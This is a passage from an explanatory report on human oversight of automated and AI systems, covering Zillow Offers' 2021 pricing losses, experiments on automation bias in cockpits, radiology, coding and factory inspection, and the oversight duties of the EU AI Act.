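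Finding no accidents would also be weak evidence of safety, because few plants have used such models for long. In February 2022 a survey by Yokogawa found no earlier case of AI directly setting the valves of a chemical plant. Suppose 100 columns had since used learned controllers for four years each, with the accident rate used above, one per 1,300 column-years. The expected number of accidents would be 400/1,300, or about 0.3, and the chance of seeing none would be 74%.

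Some failures would also leave little trace. If a safety instrumented system stops the plant in time, the company may record only a few hours of lost production. If it doesn't, investigators may find a faulty sensor and an operator who failed to notice it, but overlook the model that kept compensating for the fault. The agencies' advice to log a model's actions under its own identity would make that mistake less likely. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the US road safety regulator, but the 2025 guidance only encourages plant operators to share AI incidents voluntarily.

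Consultancies' predictions that AI will cause a major infrastructure failure by a given year may be plausible, but they add no incidents to the record.

Events that happen more often than accidents would be better evidence, because there should be enough of them to compare within a year or two. A plant could publish how often operators switched the model off, how often its limits blocked a command, and how often the level set off an alarm or a shutdown. It could give these figures per thousand hours, alongside those for manual control.

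## Zillow Offers, 2021: buying houses on a price forecast

In 2021 Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, found that its house-buying business, Zillow Offers, had paid more for thousands of houses than it later expected to get back. The failure injured nobody, but Zillow closed the business and cut a quarter of its workforce. Zillow had to wait months to find out whether it had paid the right price for a house, and it kept buying in the meantime. Operators in a chemical plant, by contrast, can often see within hours whether a new valve setting was right.

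### From an estimate to a resale

Zillow announced in April 2018 that it would become an "iBuyer", a company that uses algorithms to make quick cash offers for houses, then repairs and resells them. Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin were already doing this. Investors who later sued Zillow describe its procedure in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). When an owner asked for an offer, an analyst entered the house's details in a spreadsheet, and a machine learning model adjusted the price. If the owner accepted, an inspector estimated the cost of repairs, which Zillow subtracted from its final offer.

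The offer depended on what the house was worth now and what it would sell for three to six months later. Zillow had long published an estimate of a house's current value, the Zestimate, and from February 2021 it used this as the initial cash offer on about 900,000 houses. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for houses on the market and 7.26% for others. Asking prices probably explain much of that difference, and a house whose owner goes straight to Zillow may not have an asking price. Neither figure covers the forecast of the later sale price.

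Zillow had little room for error. It expected to earn money mainly from fees and related services, and aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the houses, or $8,000 on a $400,000 house. Holding a house cost about $225 a day, according to a Business Insider report quoted in the complaint, so a five-week delay would cost nearly $8,000.

### The purchases and the losses

Zillow bought 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021). In mid-October it stopped signing new contracts, citing a backlog of renovations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that two weeks later Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each.

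On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each house bought in the quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had already agreed to buy. It completed the purchase of 8,594 more houses in the fourth quarter.

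The final losses per house were smaller than Zillow had feared. The Real Deal (2022), a property news outlet, reported that the company lost about $25,000 on the average house before interest, and $880 million on the business. Zillow also reported a $650 million loss for its homes division in 2021, excluding interest and some other costs. About 2,000 people lost their jobs.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". On its earnings call that day, Zillow (2021) said it had made 5.76% on houses in the second quarter and expected to lose 5–7% in the fourth. Barton argued that a larger business would need too much capital to survive such swings. He also said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow, so the service disappointed most people who tried it.

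### A forecast that lags the market

A model that learns from past sales can respond to a change in the market only after the change has affected enough of those sales. If the model expects prices to grow by *g* a month, they actually grow by *g*′, and the company resells after *h* months, the forecast is too high by roughly

*h* × (*g* − *g*′).

The company can lose money even if prices keep rising. Suppose the model forecasts growth of 1.5% a month, but prices grow by only 0.5% a month. After five months the forecast is 5% too high, or $20,000 on a $400,000 house. If a shortage of builders delays the resale by two months, the error grows to 7%.

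When price growth slows across the country, nearly every forecast is too high at once, so buying more houses does not reduce the average error. If each valuation were instead wrong by about 5% independently of the others, the average error over 9,680 houses would be only about 5%/√9,680, or 0.05%.

Forecast errors also affect how many houses the company buys, which makes the problem worse. While prices were accelerating in early 2021, Zillow's offers were too low, so it bought few houses but made an unusually large profit on each. When a model lags a slowing market, its offers are too high and many owners accept. The company then loses money on more houses than it profits from, even if the errors in the two directions are equally large.

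### Which owners accept

The buyer also tends to end up with overvalued houses when the market is steady, because owners choose which offers to accept. Owners know things about their houses that are missing from the model's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour, and they can ask an estate agent for a second opinion. They will probably refuse an offer that is too low, but will be glad to sell if the model has overvalued their house.

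Suppose that the model's errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation *σ* of 5%, and that owners know the true value and accept only offers above it. Half of them accept, and the average overpayment is

*σ* × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × 5% = 4%,

or $16,000 on a $400,000 house. Over all the houses it values, the model is unbiased. The company loses money because it buys only the overvalued half.

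Lowering every offer helps less than one might expect. The table shows the effect of adjusting all offers by the same percentage of the true value, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Adjustment to every offer | Owners who accept | Average overpayment | On a $400,000 house | Total for 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | 16% | 2.6% | $10,500 | $0.17 million |
| None | 50% | 4.0% | $16,000 | $0.8 million |
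| 7% higher | 92% | 7.8% | $31,300 | $2.9 million |

With the 5% discount, owners accept only if the model has overvalued their house by more than 5%, so the company still overpays for every house it buys. Raising offers by 7% nearly doubles the number of purchases and more than triples the total loss.

Real owners are less well informed, and some will accept less than their house is worth in order to sell quickly. An iBuyer depends on those owners. But the model's errors may also be larger than 5%. If the Zestimate's errors were normally distributed, a median error of 7.26% would mean a standard deviation of nearly 11%, and the average overpayment would be 8.6%. Zillow's analysts and inspectors presumably reduced the error, because they had information about each house that the Zestimate lacked.

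An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because it averages the model's errors over all houses. Zillow could have found it by comparing the errors on houses it bought with the errors on houses whose owners refused its offer and later sold to someone else.

*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) gives another reason to distrust such tests. Buyers and sellers consult the Zestimate, so it influences the sale prices Zillow uses to measure the estimate's accuracy. This can make the model look more accurate than it is. The paper argues that an overconfident version ran without any oversight to limit the harm until Zillow updated it in June 2021. This argument concerns the public estimate, so it is only indirect evidence about the prices Zillow Offers paid.

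### Analysts who could not lower the offer

Zillow employed analysts to check prices, and the most disputed part of the case is what happened to their judgements. This account comes from the complaint, which relies on unnamed former employees and on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

By spring 2021 Zillow was far behind its annual target for purchases and was losing ground to Opendoor. Managers concluded that the model was underestimating how fast prices were rising. They started "Project Ketchup", and Zillow's software began to add money to the offers analysts had calculated. A former data scientist said that these additions averaged 7–8% by July. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of the additions could raise an offer by as much as 7%.

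A former pricing analyst said that he could change other values in his spreadsheet but not the amount the system added to an offer. At first, the system added about $10,000 to roughly one offer in ten. By September, he said, it was adding money to 90% of offers, and the largest addition he saw was $100,000. He once priced a house at $800,000, and the system added $75,000. Weekly emails told him not to be "alarmed" by such changes.

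He told his manager that the additions were distorting the prices, and she did not follow up. Other analysts complained to the machine learning team, which insisted that the system was working correctly. When Zillow asked him to review houses that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days, he always concluded that they would have sold at his price. He had a reason to favour that conclusion, because Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations. But three news organisations heard similar complaints from current and former staff, which makes the general account more credible, even if the organisations shared some sources.

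The witnesses disagree about what the additions were. The analyst believed they reflected the machine learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead. The data scientist described them as a management decision, applied on top of the model without changing it. If the analyst is right, people could not correct a faulty forecast, whereas the data scientist's account implies that managers overruled both the model and the people checking it. On either account, the analysts could recognise an overpayment but not prevent it.

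The managers had a good reason to intervene. The model had priced houses too low in early 2021, and correcting a lagging model is a proper use of human oversight. But they seem to have judged the correction by how many houses Zillow bought. A dashboard showed purchases against the target every day, while they could confirm an overpayment only when the house sold. The data scientist did not think Zillow removed the additions once it was on course to meet its target, and the analyst said Zillow kept making them until November.

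According to the former employees, Zillow also cut the rates it paid contractors by about 20% under Project Ketchup and did less work on each house, which let it deduct less for repairs from its offers. Many contractors then refused its jobs. Unrepaired houses accumulated, which added to holding costs and left Zillow exposed to changes in house prices for longer than it had planned.

### The investors' suit

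The investors sued over what Zillow had told them, since paying too much for houses is not in itself securities fraud. In August 2021 the company attributed its record purchases partly to stronger pricing models and did not mention the additions. When the bad news came out in November, its shares fell 32% in two days. The investors said they had bought shares at inflated prices because executives' statements had been too favourable.

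Zillow denied fraud and said it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" from the start, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. A federal judge refused to dismiss the investors' lawsuit in December 2022 and let them sue as a class in August 2024. An appeals court upheld the class ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's challenge in October 2026, and the company agreed to settle about three weeks later, according to Bishop's *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (2026).

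Zillow has agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and insurers will cover about $48 million of that. The agreement still needs a judge's approval, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). The payment suggests that Zillow saw a serious risk of losing at the trial planned for September 2027, but it does not establish who set the additions or how large they were.

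### The model, the target or the market

Each side had reason to prefer its own explanation. Executives could present unpredictable prices as bad luck, while the investors' lawyers needed to show that executives had knowingly misled the market. Zillow's figures allow a rough test of the two explanations. If the additions averaged 7–8%, then without them Zillow would have expected a fourth-quarter result between breaking even and a 3% profit, instead of a 5–7% loss. It would have bought far fewer houses, but its profit on each would have been roughly within its target range.

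By this calculation, the additions turned a profit into a loss. Even without them, the profit would have been smaller than the second quarter's 5.76%, probably because price growth slowed and repairs were delayed. The calculation depends heavily on one unnamed witness. If the additions averaged only half as much, Zillow would have lost money even without them, and the forecast would account for more of the loss.

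The losses also varied by city. Bank of America analysts examined more than 300 houses that Zillow had for sale and found that it had vastly overpaid in some cities, which left it exposed to even a mild cooling of the market (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). A national shock alone would not produce such differences, although local markets may have slowed at different times.

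Competitors faced the same boom and shortage of builders. One contractor told Business Insider that Redfin paid $2.25 a foot to paint a house when Zillow paid $1.35, and that contractors put Zillow's jobs last or stopped working for it. So Zillow's low pay caused at least part of the backlog that it blamed on the labour market.

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, stayed open when Zillow Offers closed, which suggests that market conditions alone don't explain the closure. But this is weak evidence that Opendoor had a better model, because Zillow had less reason to persist when it could return to its profitable advertising business. Opendoor's investors also accused it of misleading them about its pricing algorithm, and it settled for $39 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

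The most plausible explanation is that prices were harder to forecast than Zillow had assumed, and that managers took more risk to meet the growth target just as the forecasts were becoming less reliable. Better forecasts might have saved the business, but so might a rule letting analysts reject an addition, or one pausing purchases in any city where recently bought houses were selling below forecast.

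## Experiments on whether people catch a model's errors

Zillow's analysts said they could tell when the software had set an offer too high, but nobody outside the company can check how often they were right. In an experiment, researchers can check this because they know which outputs are wrong. They can also compare people who have a model's help with people who work alone, and with the model by itself.

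### Students in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. It was the first to compare the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Eighty students in a basic flight simulator kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, pressed one button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

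Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which some students worked with an aid that announced events and gave instructions, and others worked without it. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments never did. On average, students with the aid failed to respond to 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the instruments contradicted every one.

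These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors. Telling people that a system makes mistakes therefore does little to prevent errors if they still think checking is the system's job.

The aid still raised the total number of correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7. Students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If they had behaved the same way whatever the aid's error rate, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five.

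Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in simulated flights. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. The pilots later agreed that the message alone was not enough evidence.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the full results.

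| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, and only five of the radiologists were very experienced. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

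An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem, as it did in the cockpit. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median detection rate for breast cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so the AI's misses seem to have affected where they searched as well as what they concluded.

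### What 106 experiments show together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers combined tests with different scoring systems using Hedges' *g*, which is essentially the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

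The combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The choice of comparison explains why other reviews can sound much more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counted positive outcomes in 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, but an AI system can help a doctor and still do better alone than the two do together.

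People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Two of their examples show how this could work. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. If the person always keeps an answer they both got right, and picks the correct answer a fraction *q* of the time when only one of them did, the combined accuracy is

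*ah* + *q*[*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

When people looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. By this formula, when only the person or only the AI was right, people chose the correct answer about 60% of the time. Accepting every AI answer would have raised that to 69%. When people identified birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Here, when only one was right, people chose the correct answer about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if they had ignored the AI.

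This is a problem for human oversight as models improve, because more reviewers will be worse at the task than the model they check. But results varied so widely between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular job. Combinations of people and AI also did better when creating something, such as a text or an image, than when choosing between fixed options, although the gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant.

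Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants typically worked through 30 cases in one session and were never told whether they had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Those tended to report better combined performance by people and AI, but none varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

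### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly confirm that people accept a model's errors too easily, but the size of the problem depends on the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind a company would normally send to a person. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help on the 76 questions it got wrong.

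Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where they checked whether files met the requirements for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the AI helped them avoid more errors than it led them to make. For most requirements, reviewers with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone. They may have done better because each requirement gave them something specific to look for.

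Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that nothing on the screen reveals. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it passed the check but had a less obvious fault. The researchers had told the programmers that the check covered only basic functions.

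The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that their code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had fixed the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although some of the difference must be the time needed for repairs. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, but frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

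### Explanations and confidence scores

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The best industrial evidence for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, with nearly 14 years' experience on average. Each worker inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a quality score from a model. Half of the workers also saw a heat map highlighting the suspicious part of the board.

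The published accuracy rates imply roughly the following average numbers of errors.

| | Defective boards passed | Sound boards rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Workers with the score | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Workers with the score and heat map | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Workers who saw only the score corrected 86% of the model's errors but also overturned 6.5% of its correct outputs. With a model this accurate, their review does more harm than good if they overturn more than about 2.2%, according to the formula for errors left after review. With heat maps, workers corrected 97% of the errors and overturned 1.4% of the correct outputs, so their review helped. The improvement came from rejecting fewer sound boards, since they passed about as many defective ones as the model did alone. A factory that cares mainly about missed defects would have gained almost nothing from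 their review.

The workers took about five seconds per image with or without heat maps. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists and chest X-rays, heat maps were less useful for catching wrong predictions. Radiologists with heat maps were more accurate overall but overruled 51% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 58% for those without. A worker can compare a highlighted component with how the board should look, but a highlighted shadow on a lung may still be ambiguous.

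In one experiment cited in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check AI agents, including work on a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

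Berger and colleagues plausibly attribute the mixed results to whether people received feedback. In the studies they re-examined, explanations were associated with worse joint performance by people and models when people received no feedback (*g* = −0.31), and tended to be associated with better performance when they did (*g* = 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero). People can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out which answers were wrong. A factory would therefore have to pay to test some of the boards later and show inspectors the results. When defects are rare, though, such feedback can strengthen the low-prevalence effect.

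Confidence scores take less extra work to provide, since the model already calculates them, but the evidence that they help is weak. The Siemens workers who saw only a score did worse than the model.

### Judging before seeing the answer

If reviewers decide before seeing a model's output, it cannot influence their initial judgement. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that people who start from an AI's safety analysis spend most of their effort (60–70%, by his own estimate) checking what it found and too little looking for what it missed. His argument is theoretical, based on a mathematical model in which working independently removes this problem.

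*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. AI help worked best as a quality-control step, although the specialists typically did not beat the AI at finding individual awakenings.

People who judge a case before seeing an AI's answer can still change a correct answer afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered their ratings with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

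This is slow, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before the model's answer can save any time. It may be practical for the few doubtful images a factory sends to an inspector, but much less so for a controller that produces a recommendation every 15 minutes. Another option is to divide the task so that people never see the model's answer to their part. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, this avoided the lopsided result of showing people the model's answers. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled tried a fixed division of this kind.

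### Planted errors and training

The programming experiment suggests that an obvious error makes people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. But if vigilance fades at anything like this rate, one planted error per shift would do little to keep people careful for the rest of the shift.

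Planting errors more often could work better, as adding targets did in Becker and colleagues' search experiment. But it takes up reviewers' time, and the company must make sure none of the errors reaches a customer or a live control system. The company should also tell reviewers which planted errors they missed. The programmers fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

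Skitka tested training in a second experiment with 144 students and the same flight simulator. Students who learned about the two typical errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every instruction worked less well, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. No version of the training helped students catch more unannounced events, which came with no instruction to prompt a check.

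Training people in the task itself may also help. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games. Extra information about the defects did not significantly improve their accuracy when they worked alone, but it helped them correct the AI's mistakes. An hour of such training costs little compared with hiring a second inspector.

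Employers might also try to make reviewers feel more accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create that feeling, performance did not change significantly. Being watched can even make performance worse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers had help from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and about a quarter fewer of them beat the AI's accuracy when others could see how much they relied on it.

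### A second person, or a fresh one

The same experiment by Skitka also tested whether a second reviewer helped. Half of the crews had one student and half had two, both responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. But real co-pilots and control room staff have other work too, and a second person doubles the labour cost.

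A second reviewer is probably more useful when asked a different question from the first. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized gorilla that researchers had added to the scan. A colleague also looking for nodules might well miss it too. Shin found a similar weakness in AI models, which left out dangerous findings when asked only about a nodule. A second AI check with an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding in a test of 24 scenarios. This second check is cheap to run, but both checks could still miss something if their models have the same weakness.

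The main evidence for rotating staff is the older vigilance research that Bainbridge cited. Rotation can reduce fatigue, but fatigue does not explain the results of the 1999 cockpit experiment. Students with and without the aid worked equally long, in two spells of about 33 minutes, and only those with it missed many events. Frequent rotation also means that someone is often unfamiliar with the current state of the process, which matters more in a chemical plant than at an inspection table.

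### Seconds to take over a car

Drivers have no time for most of these remedies. Gaube and colleagues distinguish spotting a system's errors from taking control when it fails, which requires the person to already know what is going on. None of the experiments above measures how fast a driver can take control. By the earlier stopping-distance calculations, an alert driver had less than a second to spare in the Tempe crash and about seven seconds in the Key Largo crash. A driver who was looking away would have had to look up and find the hazard within that time.

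An alert can help only if it comes before that time runs out. Tesla's last alert in Key Largo came too late for the car to stop, even if the driver had braked instantly. The programmers readily dealt with faults that made a check fail but missed most of the silent ones, which supports making alerts early and obvious. But a car can give an early alert only if it has detected the problem itself.

### From an afternoon's test to months of work

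Model errors are far more common in experiments than at work. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, and the cockpit aid failed on 12% of events, whereas a good inspection model may be wrong once in a thousand parts. People probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they do with defects. They also have fewer chances to learn when the model tends to fail. But wrong advice does less total damage if it is rare, even if people nearly always follow it.

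Few experiments use realistic error rates because they would take too long. To show each participant 30 errors at a rate of one in a thousand, researchers would need 30,000 images, or about 42 hours of work at five seconds per image. For 48 participants, the total would be 2,000 hours.

The participants also differ from the people who do these jobs. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant and gave one of its four groups an AI system to support decisions. Most of the 92 participants were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. Experienced operators know the process better, which should help them recognise a bad recommendation. But they have seen the system work for months, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine show that professional training is not enough to prevent such mistakes.

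Long-term studies of oversight at work are rare. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A new screen that let them choose which conversations to review made the job more interesting, but they were still unsure whether their corrections mattered. The study was too small to measure changes in accuracy, but it found a loss of motivation that a short laboratory experiment would miss.

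A company can measure how often its reviewers catch a model's errors by planting known errors in their normal work. If the reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors over several months, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The company also needs to recheck a sample of the model outputs that reviewers overturned, to find out how many were correct.

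## What the law requires of overseers, and who pays when a model fails

Few laws require companies to measure how well their reviewers catch errors. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it requires effective human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

### What Articles 14 and 26 ask for

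Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse any output, and stop the system in a safe state. How much the provider must do depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and where it is used.

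These requirements resemble the list of what an overseer needs, but Article 14 does not mention the overseer's motive or the time available for each decision. A regulator could still argue that oversight without enough time is not "effective". The duty on automation bias is also weak, because overseers who are aware of the bias may still fail to resist it, and training only partly helped Skitka's students.

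The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before using the system on them.

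Zillow's analysts reportedly could not lower an offer, so they would not have met the requirement for authority. The requirement for "support" is vaguer, but it might include a sensible workload.

### Which machines and vehicles the Act covers

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have a listed use, such as being a safety component in road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or pressure equipment, if an outside body must also assess the product.

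A safety component is a component meant to prevent or reduce a danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The second half of the definition covers systems that are not sold as safety equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas burner more efficient. Saving gas is not a safety function, but the software counts as a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide.

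The same draft lists a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell, and lane assistance in a car, but Article 14 does not apply directly to either. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move machinery into a group of products governed mainly by their own safety laws. The Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law. Vehicles were already in that group, and the European Commission's *Article 109* only requires the Commission to take the oversight requirements "into account" when it adopts certain later vehicle rules.

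| System | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Model that adjusts traffic lights | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that stops a robot arm for a person | No; matching machinery rules are due by 2 August 2028 |
| Driver assistance or self-driving software | No; later vehicle rules must take it into account |
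| Camera that grades steel for surface defects | Probably not |
| Model that values houses for a buyer | Probably not |

The steam-saving controller in Yokkaichi would be a harder case if it were in Europe. Its purpose is efficiency, so whether the oversight requirements applied would depend on whether it was part of a regulated product and whether its failure could endanger people. ENEOS could point to the separate safety equipment, but an engineer could reply that a failing controller makes that equipment activate more often.

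The machinery amendment requires the Commission to carry over Article 14 and several other provisions of the AI Act, but not Article 26. The maker of a robot's person detector will therefore have to design it for oversight, but the factory that runs it will not have the Act's duty to choose a competent overseer and give them authority. General workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but it was not written to address automation bias.

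### When a human operator takes a system out of the rules

Some of the European Commission's draft examples for electricity grids depend on a person being present. *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a model that warns a control centre of an approaching outage as not high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options and is one precaution among several. The Commission reasons that a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage.

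That is true of false alarms but not of misses. An operator who is used to reliable warnings may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as the students in the simulated cockpit did. If the operator would otherwise have checked the readings, a warning the model fails to give can lead to an outage that would not have happened without the model.

The draft is also hard to apply consistently. A model that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. The difference is presumably how much depends on the decision, but both models advise a person, and either may be wrong.

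The EDPS takes nearly the opposite approach. It advises organisations to presume that a system is deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly. This advice is not an interpretation of the law, but it fits the experiments better than the Commission's draft does. Under the draft, a company can avoid the duty to provide effective oversight partly by pointing to an operator whose effectiveness nobody has checked.

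### A later start, and an exemption for older designs

The main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for components of regulated products. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes, but they cannot enforce the postponed duties until those duties apply.

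For most of these systems, the only duty already in force that concerns people's competence is the one on "AI literacy", and the amendment weakened it. Companies used to have to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level.

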